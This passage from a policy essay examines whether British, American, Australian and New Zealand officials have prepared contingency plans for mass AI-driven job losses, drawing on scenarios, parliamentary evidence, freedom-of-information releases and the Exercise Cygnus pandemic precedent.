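None of the scenarios includes an unemployment rate, so a finance ministry could not use them to estimate the cost of a response. "Recession-era" could mean several rates in Britain, where unemployment peaked at 8.5% after the 2008 financial crisis, at 10.7% in the early 1990s and at 11.9% in 1984. Britain's labor force is about 36 million, and unemployment in the third quarter of 2026 was 4.6%. A rise to 8.5% would put about 1.4 million more people out of work, and a rise to 11.9% about 2.6 million. If each of them cost the government £10,000 a year in benefits and lost tax, an invented but plausible figure, the total would be £14 billion or £26 billion a year.

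The number of people displaced would be larger than either figure. If half of them find other work, 1.4 million extra unemployed people means about 2.8 million lost their jobs. The office expects many of those who find work to accept lower pay or less security, so a plan that only helped the unemployed would miss them.

The office did not estimate how likely each scenario is, on the grounds that scenarios are for situations where nobody can work out the odds. That is a fair reason, because any number for 2030 would be close to a guess. But in the previous section's worked example, a minister's decision to publish a plan depends on the probability of the shock, which the office does not provide. A minister who prefers to wait can treat the severe scenarios as remote without contradicting any official estimate.

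Every page of the Government Office for Science PDF carries a line saying that the scenarios are not government policy. The office also left out the government's response, so the public can read in detail about mass unemployment but nothing about what anyone would do for the unemployed.

The office expected departments to fill this gap. It recommended three kinds of exercise, including one that tests plans against sudden shocks and has contingency plans among its listed results. It also included a worked example from the health department, which used three of the five scenarios, including the two severe ones, to look for weak points in its own strategies. The department reinterpreted four of the uncertainties for its own work (access, security, adoption and global cooperation) and assumed high AI capability. Labor displacement was not one of the four, although the department did look at effects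 on its workforce.

Twelve departments, including the Treasury, took part in the scenario workshops, along with the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI systems. The Department for Work and Pensions, which pays unemployment benefits and runs the job centers, is not named as a participant. It may have contributed in other ways, but its omission would be odd if ministers had seen the workshops as a first step toward a jobs plan.

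### Ministers in front of the Business and Trade Committee

In June the minister Darren Jones warned about AI and the benefits bill. The office's Transformation Economy describes the same pressure on public finances. On July 8 three other ministers gave evidence to the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. The transcript, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), is the fullest public record of what the government thought that summer. Britain was about to change prime minister, so none of the three could promise much.

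Madders asked whether the business department favored any of the five scenarios and whether its approach to regulation would depend on the answer. Blair McDougall, the minister for small business, talked about encouraging investment and did not choose one. When a member asked about the office's warning that AI could cause "existential harms", Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that scenario had a low probability, a judgment the officials who wrote it had declined to make. He added that he still took it seriously because the impact would be so great.

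The first direct question about job losses was the 39th of 43. Chris Bloore asked what work had been done on the possibility that retraining would fail and people would lose their jobs. Kate Dearden, the employment rights minister, described the evidence that AI reduces employment as "quite inconclusive" and stressed the need to introduce the technology fairly. She did not mention any preparation for large job losses.

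Narayan then told the committee that the AI industry had needed about 180 days to add $1 billion of revenue in 2023 and now needed less than two days. Studies of which tasks AI can do also suggested that well-paid office workers, and women in particular, were the most exposed. Yet the national figures showed no net loss of jobs in Britain and no consistent pattern by age, sex or region. These findings can all be true because, as explained earlier, a mild future and a severe one look much the same in their first years.

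When Madders asked how many people worked in the future of work unit, Narayan did not have the number and offered to write with it. He said the unit had become the AI Economics Institute, which had a wider remit and was chaired by Simon Johnson, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate. In June the institute had published its first major work, which used data from private firms to track AI's effect on jobs as it happens.

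The closest the ministers came to a published plan was McDougall's promise of "jobs plans" for the sectors in the government's industrial strategy. The plans will cover each sector's need for workers and the effects of AI. The government chose the sectors for their growth potential, but they include technology, finance and professional services, the three where firms lay people off in Open Frontier. A jobs plan that dealt only with recruitment would leave out the layoffs that could happen there.

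Ministers were more precise about the benefits of AI. McDougall told the committee that the economy would gain about £7.5 billion if the government trained 10 million workers in AI skills and each became 1% more productive, but nobody offered a comparable figure for losses.

### A top priority, with no text

On September 28, at an event during the Labour Party's annual conference, Narayan went much further. He said that one of his top priorities was to draw up a contingency plan for severe disruption to the jobs market, as Koopman (2026) reported in *UK draws up contingency plan for 'unprecedented' AI job losses* for the London newspaper City AM. The plan could include changes to labor policy and regulation.

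He repeated that there was no evidence of AI reducing overall employment in Britain. But he said that ministers could not dismiss the chance of AI affecting jobs on an "unprecedented" scale, and that official figures might be missing part of the effect. One technology company had told him it was hiring fewer people because it had automated some tasks. A count of AI layoffs would miss such a firm, because it fires nobody and doesn't have to mention AI.

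Between July and September, the minister moved from describing uncertain evidence to planning for a bad outcome, even though the national figures had hardly changed. Unemployment was 4.9% in the three months to July, 0.2 points higher than a year before. He seems to have changed how he dealt with the uncertainty. In July he had argued that a disaster is worth preparing for even if it is unlikely, and in September he applied the same logic to jobs.

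Narayan's statement puts Britain on the third of the five steps from talk to commitment, where a plan has been announced but not published. As reported, he gave no deadline, budget or trigger, and did not say which department would carry out the plan. Other ministers control the main tools for helping people who lose their jobs.

### The answers in November

Catherine Fookes, a Labour member of parliament, sent two written questions on AI and jobs to the Department for Work and Pensions that month. The first, in UK Parliament's *Employment* (2026), asked what the work and pensions secretary had discussed with Cabinet colleagues about AI's effect on entry-level jobs. Andrew Western, a junior minister, answered on November 16 without describing any discussion. The omission may mean little, because ministers by convention keep Cabinet discussions private.

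Western listed the government's measures. To respond to labor market shocks, the government had set up the AI Economics Institute, which would receive £23 million from the Budget. It was offering free AI training to every adult, aiming to reach 10 million workers by 2030. More than 400,000 young people were getting AI training through the TechFirst scheme, and the government was developing apprenticeships and work placements.

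He also wrote that there was little evidence of employers "replacing workers with AI today". That does not answer a question about entry-level jobs, because an employer can stop recruiting graduates without replacing any workers. Narayan had made nearly the same point seven weeks earlier.

Fookes asked a second, narrower question in UK Parliament's *Labour Market* (2026) about how the department was monitoring AI's effects on graduate jobs and on entry-level jobs in general. On November 30 Western replied that it was actively monitoring the impact and listed most of the same programs. He did not name a statistic that the department watches for either group, or a level that would cause concern.

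Neither answer mentions a contingency plan. Fookes had not asked for one, so the omission does not prove that work on it had stopped. But Western's answer covered apprenticeships at data centers, and it was an obvious place to disclose a plan for mass job losses if the department was helping to write one. Narayan's officials may not yet have involved the people who run unemployment benefits, or Western may have known about the work and preferred not to draw attention to it.

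The measures he did list are meant to increase the number of people who can work with AI. This would help most in the Augmented Growth scenario, where firms want more of them, and much less in Transformation Economy, where firms need fewer people in most office roles however well trained they are. The £23 million for the institute pays for research. If it were spent on supporting unemployed people instead, it would cover 2,300 of them for a year at the hypothetical £10,000 each used above.

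### November 30

On the day of Western's second answer, Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July, appeared before the Liaison Committee, senior members of parliament who question the prime minister. Three days earlier, attackers using AI had hit the Department for Work and Pensions' computer systems. According to the committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026), Burnham said that officials had put a "well-rehearsed plan" into action. They took services offline to protect people's data. Regular benefit payments continued, but people could not use the website to make new claims or update existing ones.

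This department had a rehearsed plan for one kind of AI shock, and Burnham was happy to talk about it. The comparison with jobs is not entirely fair, because a cyberattack is much easier to plan for. It has an obvious start, a foreign enemy everyone can blame, and a fairly short list of responses. The cyberattack plan also worked without the public having read it, so the absence of a published jobs plan does not prove that nobody is ready. But officials can take a website offline by themselves, whereas a jobs plan would need employers, colleges and local councils to play their parts, which they cannot rehearse without seeing the plan.

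The attack had taken down the service for new claims, which hundreds of thousands of people would need if AI put them out of work within a few months.

Burnham also told the committee about a letter that the AI Security Institute had sent the day before. The institute believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. He quoted the letter's main conclusions and promised to publish it that afternoon. He then set out principles for keeping humans in control of AI, which he wants other countries to discuss when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

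Later in the session, Burnham said that the importance of AI had changed beyond belief in his four months in office. He admitted that he "had to be persuaded" to appoint an AI minister to the Cabinet, and said he was now extremely relieved that he had done so. Freedman (2026) quotes these remarks in *What's Plan B?*, an essay on the government's options for an AI jobs crisis.

Kendall, by then out of the Cabinet, published a post the same day headed "Prepare or decline". In the passage Freedman quotes, she says the effect of AI on jobs is arguably a more immediate and pressing concern than the existential risks that dominate public debate. Within eighteen months, Kendall had been in charge of the benefits system, as work and pensions secretary, and then of AI policy, as head of the technology department. The government published no plan for AI job losses in that time either.

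She also criticized a recent report on youth unemployment by Alan Milburn, a former Labour health secretary. Milburn accepts that AI could have a large effect on young people's jobs, but his proposals assume that there will be plenty of vacancies for them. Freedman had already made the same criticism, and points out that Milburn has no alternative if the vacancies are not there. If employers are hiring fewer beginners, better preparation may mostly change which young people get the remaining jobs.

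Freedman also cites a Guardian report of a "last minute scramble" to add AI policies to the government's forthcoming ten-year plan. The full plan is not out, so it may still cover job losses.

### Which explanations fit

Inattention explains the first months of Burnham's government better than blame avoidance does. A prime minister who doubted that AI needed a minister in the Cabinet was probably not hiding a plan for its worst effects. The late scramble over the ten-year plan also suggests inattention, as does the responsible minister not knowing the size of the future of work unit. But other parts of the government were paying attention. The Government Office for Science had written two sets of scenarios by June 2026, and officials from most departments had been to its workshops. Someone with the authority to order a plan could have read the scenarios. Since September 28, inattention has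 been a poor excuse for the AI minister, who has called the plan a top priority.

Real uncertainty is consistent with much of what ministers have done. They say the evidence is inconclusive and are spending £23 million on an institute to improve it, which is sensible when nobody knows which scenario is coming. But uncertainty does not explain why they have not published a cheap, conditional plan.

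The outlook is also less uncertain for young workers than for everyone else. In four of the five scenarios, including the mildest, junior or entry-level staff are among the first to lose out. The office advises departments to look for actions that make sense in several scenarios, and help for people starting their careers is an obvious candidate. Military planners use a similar approach, called capability-based planning, to build abilities that would be useful in many different wars.

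The evidence for blame avoidance is mixed. Western's answers avoided the hardest part of each question. McDougall gave a figure for the gains from AI, but nobody gave one for the losses. Kendall called for preparation more urgently after she left the Cabinet, as the theory predicts, although a former minister may also want to criticize her successors. Voters could also easily blame the government for job losses, because it has encouraged firms to adopt AI. Narayan told the committee in July that most of the government's effort went into spreading the technology.

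On the other hand, ministers chose to publish the June scenarios, and Narayan chose to mention a plan at his party's conference. A minister trying to avoid attention would not have described the possible effect on jobs as unprecedented, because everyone can now ask him where the plan is. Burnham likewise chose to release a frightening letter about AI within a day of receiving it. But that letter was about losing control of AI, which he could present as a global problem, and he had international proposals ready to accompany it. He would have to answer for a rise in British unemployment himself.

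Narayan's announcement may have earned him some credit for preparing while sparing him arguments about who would pay. That would fit a weaker form of blame avoidance, in which ministers are willing to say that they are planning but not what is in the plan. It is also possible that he meant what he said and that his officials had been at work for only a few weeks. Ten weeks is not long to write a plan that involves several departments. If there is still no text after a year, that explanation will be much harder to believe.

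The case counts against two of the other explanations. The government published its scenarios, which it would not have done if ministers feared that talk of mass unemployment would bring it about. The AI minister, who also leads the taskforce on using AI for growth, has said the most about job losses, while the Department for Work and Pensions, which has no growth strategy to protect, has said very little. If ministers were protecting a growth strategy, those promoting AI should have said the least.

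Fear of the cost is harder to rule out. As reported, Narayan mentioned only labor policy and regulation as possible parts of the plan, and neither needs much Treasury money. Nobody has promised more generous or longer-lasting benefits for displaced workers. A government that expected the Transformation Economy scenario, in which tax revenue falls as claims rise, would have good reason not to promise them early.

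The election timetable gives ministers another reason to wait. Britain must hold its next general election by August 2029, and in both severe scenarios the large losses begin that year. Ministers who published a plan in 2027 would face two years of questions about it before the election, and much of the benefit would go to whoever was in office afterward.

None of this shows whether Narayan's officials have a finished draft, a few pages of notes or nothing. Only their files could settle that, and nobody has leaked or released them.

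## The United States and Australia: what leaks and released files show

Officials in Washington, Canberra and Wellington have also discussed AI in private, and the public has seen part of what they said. In the United States, that information came mostly from anonymous briefings. People who talk to reporters choose what to repeat, and they tend to pass on the dramatic parts, because few would risk their careers to reveal a forecast of steady employment. Unlike with the leaked Yellowhammer document, readers have no text to check these accounts against.

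The Australian and New Zealand documents came out through freedom-of-information requests, which tend to produce harmless papers. Officials decide what to release, and the law lets them withhold advice on questions that ministers have not settled, which would usually include a draft contingency plan. They also search only for what was requested.

A department's refusal to release a plan for AI job losses is weak evidence that the plan exists. In a hypothetical group of 100 departments, 20 have a draft plan and refuse 90% of requests for it. The other 80 have only notes and emails, but they protect those too and refuse 60% of requests. If each department receives one request, 18 with a plan and 48 without one refuse. Only 18 of the 66 refusals, or 27%, come from a department with a plan, a little above the 20% an outsider would have estimated before asking.

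### What the president and his officials say

Tech Times UK's *Trump Says AI Will Create 'Millions and Millions' of Jobs* (2026) reports that Donald Trump predicted in September that AI would add jobs, while he was defending the data centers that AI companies are building. In June a reporter asked him whether AI could cause truckers to lose their jobs. "Right now, they're not," he replied, according to ABC News' *AI is plowing through the workplace* (2026). Trump answered a question about the future with a statement about the present, much as Andrew Western did in Britain when he wrote that few employers were replacing workers with AI "today".

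The Labor Department has been a little more forthcoming. In a late 2025 post, *The Trump Administration's AI Action Plan is bringing agility to America's workforce*, Keith Sonderling, then deputy labor secretary and now acting secretary, wrote that the greatest challenge AI poses for the workforce "will likely not be job loss" but the speed of the change. Others outside government agree with him about job losses. Ken Clark, who runs the workforce group EmployIndy, told a Senate hearing in July that AI was "reshaping far more jobs than it's replacing", as Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026) reported. But if speed is the main danger, that is a reason to write a plan early, because a fast change leaves little time to write one once it has begun.

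The best-known account of private worry behind the public confidence is a New York Times report of September 18. Earlier that week, after AI industry leaders called for a slowdown, Trump said the warnings were exaggerated and blamed "negative forces", according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). Raw Story's *Trump frantically papers over disputes in his White House* (2026), which summarizes the Times report for a left-leaning audience, says insiders attribute this stance to fear for the markets, and that Trump worries any pause in AI-driven growth could bring down the wider economy. It also reports that some officials who used to laugh at talk of AI-enabled cyberattacks, biological weapons or interference with military systems privately no longer do.

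Job losses are not among the worries in that summary, so it is not evidence that the White House is quietly planning for mass unemployment. It does suggest a reason for the White House's public optimism. A president who believes AI investment is holding up the economy would probably dislike warnings about jobs as much as warnings about safety, though this is an inference from the account, and no insider is quoted saying so. This would fit the growth-strategy explanation better than blame avoidance, since the aim would be to keep investment coming.

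According to the same summary, no single official coordinates AI policy, and several White House staff working on AI security have left. If so, a jobs plan probably does not exist, because the Labor Department, the Treasury and the states would have to agree on it and nobody is responsible for bringing them together. The sources may also have been acting on a grievance. The investor David Sacks had successfully lobbied to weaken an order that would have put new AI systems through government safety checks, and officials who lose an argument like that have a motive to brief reporters.

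### Research without a response

In its AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, the Trump administration told the Labor Department to create a hub for research on AI and work. The hub's tasks include scenario planning for "a range of potential AI impact levels", according to FedScoop's *Labor Department nears launch of AI workforce hub* (2026). So, at least on paper, the administration has ordered its officials to study severe outcomes, whatever the president says in public.

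Sonderling expected the hub to open in January 2026. In April Taylor Stockton, the Department of Labor's chief innovation officer, said only that it was due in "the coming months". In July the department's *AI Workforce Hub* page still described it in the future tense, and mentioned data and research but no scenarios. The delay may have an innocent cause, as Stockton said the department was persuading companies to share data they had never given the government before.

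Forty-one organizations had signed up as founding partners by July, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Walmart and the job sites Indeed and LinkedIn. Their records could show a fall in hiring months before official surveys do. But several of them sell AI, and all take part voluntarily, so a company whose data looked bad could presumably share less. None of the 41 is a labor union, although Stockton called unions a "really important stakeholder".

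*Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts*, a paper from the AI governance research institute GovAI, warns that uncertainty could leave policymakers unprepared for disruption and that a shortage of skilled people could slow the adoption of AI. The hub could reduce that uncertainty, but no federal document sets out what the government would do if the hub's figures turned bad.

The rest of the federal effort is mostly training and more research. In April the Department of Labor (2026) agreed with the National Science Foundation to study how AI is changing labor markets and to help workers move between jobs. It has also published a framework for teaching AI skills and promised to add them to apprenticeships. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Workforce Development Programs at the Department of Labor* (2026), the laws that authorize the department's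 training programs do not mention AI. The department has therefore added it by administrative action, which a later secretary could reverse just as easily. Darrell West of Brookings told Garekar (2026), in *AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America*, that the administration had cut programs that gave workers new skills.

### Bills and equity stakes

Members of Congress have been more willing than the White House to talk about AI job losses, and some of their bills have support from both parties. Republican senator Jim Banks introduced the AI Workforce PREPARE Act in December 2025, and Democrat John Hickenlooper is campaigning for it with him. The bill would write the research hub into law, add questions about AI to federal surveys, and require employers to disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff.

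That last rule would miss firms that hire fewer young people, a pattern that Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, also described at the July hearing. In November 2025, Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, proposed a broader bill that would also make large firms report jobs they left unfilled because of AI. Both bills rely on employers to name the cause, and even firms that now practice "AI washing" would have a reason to blame something else if an official report brought them bad press.

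On June 5 Trump told reporters that he had been talking to AI executives about a partnership that could make the American public "rich". Garekar reported that the idea was for the government to own shares in AI companies. Four days later the Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk* cited four unnamed people who said the claim had surprised some of the leading firms. These people may have wanted to distance their companies from an unwelcome idea. But if they were right, Trump had made it sound as though negotiations were under way when they had hardly begun.

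Even a large government stake in AI companies would not be a contingency plan for displaced workers. If the government owned $1 trillion of AI shares that paid 3% a year, the $30 billion would come to about $88 for each of 340 million Americans, or $30,000 for each of a million displaced workers. Trump spoke of the public as a whole. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator, has proposed a sovereign wealth fund financed by a one-time 50% tax on AI companies' stock, and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren wants higher taxes on corporations, capital gains and data centers. These proposals would raise far more than any training program costs, but they would still need rules about who gets the money and when.

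Ron Wyden's Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act comes closest to a contingency plan because it sets a condition for extra help. The bill would double the duration of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumped, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). Blake (2026) reported in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* that the threshold is 8.5% and that the bill would also cover more kinds of worker. Wyden, a Democrat, said Congress "has a responsibility to help the country prepare". He introduced the bill on October 23, eleven days before the midterm elections, which suggests he expected the subject to gain votes, or at least not to lose them.

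The Democrats won both houses and take over in January 2027. They plan to introduce many bills on AI systems and data centers, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), whereas the Republican Congress mostly promoted AI. McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, expects stiff opposition from the administration. Trump can veto what they pass, but he must do so publicly and give a reason. Limiting the agenda, the first of Weaver's blame-avoidance strategies, works much less well for a president once the other party decides what Congress votes on.

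Garekar suggests another reason Washington has moved slowly. AI job losses are scattered, whereas factory closures hit particular towns in the Midwest and gave their representatives something to fight for. Technology companies are also major political donors, and unions represent only a small share of the office workers at risk. Whether or not ministers and presidents fear blame, they may hear more from the companies that gain than from people who have not yet lost anything.

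Private groups and states have started to fill the gap, though the private groups cannot extend unemployment insurance. RAISE US, a nonprofit founded by the Democrat Gina Raimondo and the Republican Eric Holcomb, has more than $500 million for training and is working with Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah rather than with the federal government. Raimondo, a former commerce secretary, talks openly about unemployment that "could destabilize our country and our democracy". Because she no longer holds office, she can say this without being asked why her department has no plan. In December a task force set up by the chipmaker Nvidia and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy group, made 19 recommendations on AI and work. EconoTimes' *U.S. AI Task Force Urges Action* (2026) reports that the task force wants them designed or in place within 12 to 24 months.

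### Australia's drafts and deleted pages

Australia published a National AI Plan on December 2, 2025, and the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (DISR) later released some of the emails and drafts behind it. On November 6, someone whose name the department redacted, probably in a minister's office, sent back a draft with comments. The writer wanted a longer section on worker impacts and "how we will monitor and deal with these", and wanted it to make clear that technology in general causes such harms. The examples were surveillance and work intensification, meaning pressure to do more in the same hours, and the email did not mention layoffs.

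The department released two versions of one paragraph on workers and unions. The version sent on November 16 included a promise to keep "maintaining" workplace rules that promote fairness. About ten days later, the promise had changed to "ensuring" that the rules promote it. The first wording implies that the rules are already fair, while the second leaves room to change them. The editors also changed "consultation" with workers to "meaningful consultation". The edits made the wording slightly stronger but added no money, deadline or measure for people who lose their jobs.

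According to papers from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, the published plan in practice required the department to review workplace law to make sure it responded to the risks of AI. This is a smaller task than ensuring fair rules, because officials can finish a review without changing any rules. The review looks for gaps in employment and safety law on matters such as surveillance, discrimination and consultation. It also covers redundancy, one of several parts of the Fair Work Act, the main employment law, that AI may affect. Redundancy law sets what workers get when they lose their jobs, but it barely covers what happens if there are no other jobs to go to.

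Officials became vaguer about publishing the review. In talking points for a parliamentary hearing in February 2026, they wrote that they intended to share it, but that this was "ultimately a matter for the Minister/Government". Slides dated April 9 listed consultation with unions and employers, "then publication". The minister's speaking notes in a May briefing gave no date and explained that members of a forum on AI and employment should contribute before the government finished the review. This change could be blame avoidance or a normal part of consultation.

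The department blanked out at least 65 of the 94 pages it released. For nine of them it cited section 47C of Australia's Freedom of Information Act, which protects officials' opinions and advice on undecided questions. For the other 56 it cited only section 22, which lets a department remove material that is irrelevant to the request. Departments usually cite irrelevance honestly, so the blank pages are weak evidence of a hidden plan.

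The files also cannot show that no plan for mass job losses exists. The request appears to have been about the review of workplace law, so officials would have deleted any page about mass job losses as irrelevant. They deleted as irrelevant seven of the twelve pages of the April slides, titled "Policy response – labour market and workplace impacts of AI". The remaining slides are nearly all about the review, although one has a heading about continuing to monitor the labor market. A new request for the missing slides would be an easy way to check whether they cover mass job losses.

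The visible pages give the government's motive for protecting workers. Officials wrote several times that people need to trust AI before workplaces will adopt it. A briefing for parliamentary questions in May opens with the question of what the government is doing to support adoption "to drive productivity". A growth strategy can therefore lead a government to speak publicly about AI and work. Australia's led to promises of fair treatment at work, which reassure people who expect to keep their jobs.

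### New Zealand's advice to ministers

In May 2026, New Zealand's Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment wrote a briefing for a group of ministers who work on the labor market. A member of the public asked for it on June 25, and on July 22 Louise Upston (2026), the minister for social development and employment, released it with only personal details removed.

Officials told the ministers that rapid displacement and mass unemployment appeared unlikely, and that there was "not a strong case to develop reactive policy options" for them. They applied an Australian agency's occupation scores to New Zealand's workforce. Only about 2% of workers were in occupations where AI could already do most of the tasks, mainly programmers, accountants and call center staff. More than a third of occupations had high potential for AI to help workers. Change was also already common in New Zealand's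 labor market, where about a fifth of workers switch jobs every year.

The 2% figure depends on what AI could do when the Australian agency scored the tasks. It does not show how many jobs will be at risk after several more years of progress, which a contingency plan has to address. The officials warned that AI could spread faster than expected or improve enough to affect more jobs. They proposed to keep updating a dashboard every six months and checking media reports every month, and expected the first signs to appear in countries that adopt AI sooner. But the briefing does not specify what level on the dashboard should prompt ministers to act, or what they should do.

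This is the clearest evidence from the three countries that officials are not hiding alarm. Officials writing in confidence were about as calm as American officials are in public, and they recommended no plan because they did not think one was needed. Their reasoning has a weakness, though, because governments routinely plan for unlikely events, as New Zealand does for earthquakes that probably won't happen this year.

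Upston's reply also shows that officials tend to withhold proposals rather than bad figures. She released a second paper by the same ministry, dated the same day, about young people not in work, education or training. The rate for 15- to 24-year-olds had reached 14.4%, the highest since 2009. The paper does not attribute this to AI, but in it officials asked whether existing programs could cope if the rate rose further. The ministry left the figures in but removed two of the four recommendations and some of the proposed next steps.

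### Why the law protects advice

The missing recommendations fall under two grounds for withholding information in New Zealand's Official Information Act. One keeps advice to ministers confidential, and the other protects the "free and frank expression of opinions" by officials. Most democracies have similar rules, with different limits.

| Country | What officials can withhold | Limits |
|---|---|---|
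| United States | Opinions and advice inside agencies before a decision | The agency must foresee actual harm from release, and the protection ends after 25 years |
| Australia | Opinions, advice and consultation that feed into a decision | Officials must release the material unless that would be against the public interest, but this test does not apply to Cabinet papers |
| New Zealand | Confidential advice to ministers, and free and frank opinions | Officials must weigh the public interest, and the Ombudsman can review their decision |

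The US Freedom of Information Act does not cover the president's closest advisers. Their records come under a separate law, and the public can start to request them five years after a president leaves office, which will be January 2034 if Trump serves out his term. This helps explain why outsiders learn about White House discussions from anonymous insiders, while Australians and New Zealanders can read government emails.

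The argument for keeping advice confidential is that officials need to be frank. An estimate of the cost of 12% unemployment is useful, but if it became public, journalists would present it as a forecast. Officials who expect that may soften the paper or give the warning by phone, which leaves no record for the next minister. Ministers also need to consider unpopular options, if only to reject them. Peter Shergold, a former head of Australia's public service, made this argument in a 2015 review of government failures and recommended stronger protection for advice.

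One objection is that the evidence for this chilling effect is thin. Robert Hazell, Ben Worthy and Mark Glover of University College London studied the first years of Britain's freedom of information law and found little sign that it had made advice less frank. Such an effect is hard to measure, because nobody can count the memos officials decided not to write. Publication can also improve advice. Anyone can now check New Zealand's 2% figure and point out that it leaves out future progress, and the ministry could use that criticism to improve its estimate.

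Australia's Robodebt scheme is a strong example of the harm secrecy can do. From 2015 the government used a flawed calculation to demand money back from people who had received welfare benefits. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method would not be lawful, but the public did not see that advice for years, and the scheme raised unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. In 2023 the royal commission that investigated the scheme argued that Cabinet papers should lose their automatic exemption from disclosure, so that officials would have to justify secrecy case by case, but the government rejected the idea.

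Neither side of this argument supports keeping advice secret forever. Officials need protection most while ministers are deciding, and much less after a decision, even a decision to do nothing. New Zealand's briefing on AI came out about nine weeks after officials sent it, and there is no sign that it alarmed anyone.

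## The pandemic: a withheld exercise and a missing economic plan

New Zealand's officials had told ministers nothing very alarming about AI, so releasing their advice did the government little harm. British officials withheld a more damaging report, finished in 2017, which concluded that the country could not cope with a severe flu pandemic. The public read it only after a leak in 2020, when Covid-19 was already spreading. The pandemic also forced governments to replace the wages of millions of people within weeks, without a plan. This was the closest recent test of an improvised response to mass job losses.

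### Exercise Cygnus

Over three days in October 2016, more than 950 people acted out a severe flu pandemic in an exercise called Cygnus. According to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Annex A* (2020), they came from that department and 12 others, the health service, the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish governments, local services and several prisons. The scenario was close to the "reasonable worst case", the worst version of an event that officials think is plausible enough to plan for. It began late in the outbreak to overload hospitals and other services and see which failed. The participants did not practice stopping the disease from spreading.

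Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2017) criticized "silo planning" and found that some organizations did not understand what would happen if half the population were affected. The agency judged the chain of command sound but concluded that the country's plans, policies and capability were "not currently sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". It drew 22 lessons about coordination between organizations, emergency changes to the law, the public's likely reaction, and the capacity to expand services such as hospitals and social care.

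Ministers responded in February 2017, when a committee chaired by Theresa May, then prime minister, ordered a program of work across government. Officials drafted a pandemic bill, which became the basis of the Coronavirus Act in 2020, and improved their plans for handling a large number of deaths. But the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) found that by January 2020 the program was two years behind schedule and the government had in effect abolished the committee that started it.

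An internal UK Government (2023) analysis, dated June 2020 and released by the Inquiry three years later, lists progress on each of the 22 lessons. Officials had fully dealt with eight, partly dealt with six and were still working on the other eight, so 14 remained incomplete five months after the virus reached Britain. This count understates progress in some areas and overstates it in others. Officials listed the use of antiviral drugs as ongoing partly because they keep those plans under permanent review. But they listed hospital surge planning as complete because they had written two internal briefing papers, although in November 2019 the health service was still writing guidance for its staff.

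### Four years without publication

Everyone who took part in Cygnus received the report, and officials shared a shorter version with local emergency planners through a secure website. But in local government's account, Whitehall kept the lessons secret from councils, as the Inquiry heard and Peters, in *Lloyd*, reported for the local government magazine The MJ. Both accounts could be true if the document reached emergency planners but not the people who ran councils or their care services.

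The public had no access to the report. When Covid arrived, journalists, members of parliament and campaigners asked for it, and the health department, the Cabinet Office, the Home Office and Public Health England all refused. Officials set out the reasons in a memo to Matt Hancock, then health secretary, on May 14, 2020. According to *Future Handling of the Report into Exercise Cygnus* (Dodds, 2020), ministers and officials needed to be able to discuss the lessons with complete candor while they turned them into policy. Publishing the report during a pandemic might also confuse or frighten people, because the exercise had tested extreme measures, and it could increase pressure to release reports on other exercises, including some about deliberate attacks.

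The exercise was three and a half years old by then, so the need for candor was a weak reason for secrecy. The department argued that some of the work was unfinished, but that reasoning lets a government that works slowly keep its failings private for longer. The department's lawyers put the chance of losing on appeal at 50% to 70%.

In the memo, officials also discussed bad publicity, while noting that it was not a valid reason for refusing a freedom-of-information request. They predicted that full release would bring at least a day of hostile coverage, as journalists looked for evidence of failure. If ministers kept refusing, officials expected protective equipment, testing and the lockdown to dominate the news anyway. This is unusually direct evidence that officials weighed blame when they considered whether to publish, but they still advised ministers to release the full report and accept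 some blame.

By then, *The Guardian* had already put the report on its website, on May 7, so there was little left to protect. Officials wanted ministers to agree on publication by May 22, but the government did not release the report until October 20, four years to the day after the exercise ended. The memo does not explain the five-month delay. Ministers may have feared the coverage or been busy with the pandemic. The campaigners who had threatened to sue said in Leigh Day's *Response To Announcement Of Publication Of Cygnus Report* (2020) that the document matched the leaked one and left out the full findings. Parallel Parliament's *Exercise Cygnus* records that the department later told parliament the published document was the complete report.

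Secrecy also made it easier to exaggerate progress. In May, officials told Hancock that there were "no major gaps" in how the government had carried out the lessons. Six weeks later, an internal count listed 14 of the 22 as incomplete. In October, ministers told parliament that they had accepted all 22 and acted on each, according to Parallel Parliament (2020), a website that republishes parliamentary records. That was defensible if starting work counts as acting, but nobody outside government could check it against the internal count until 2023.

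### Whether secrecy caused the inaction

The Inquiry blamed the inaction mainly on competing demands for staff, on bureaucracy and on the loss of experience as people changed jobs. It said wider publication might have prompted outsiders to comment, but called a lack of openness only "a possible cause".

Preparing for a no-deal Brexit did the most visible damage to pandemic planning. In January 2019 the Cabinet Office team responsible for emergencies paused everything except that work and a few essential activities. Northern Ireland stopped updating its guidance on expanding health and social care, and Scotland's pandemic board did not meet for about seven months. Ministers told the Inquiry that the Brexit preparations also had benefits, leaving the government with about 15,000 extra staff, larger stocks of medicine and a better understanding of supply chains. The Inquiry accepted some of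 this, and also thought the Cygnus work would have missed its 2018 deadline even without Brexit.

Other evidence counts against secrecy as the main cause. The people who had to act already had the report. It was unpublished in both cases, yet Scotland had 8 of the 22 recommendations incomplete when Covid struck, compared with 14 in the UK-wide count, though the two counts may not use the same standard. Publication doesn't guarantee action either. The government's 2011 flu pandemic strategy was public, and everyone involved knew it needed updating, but it stayed in place until 2026.

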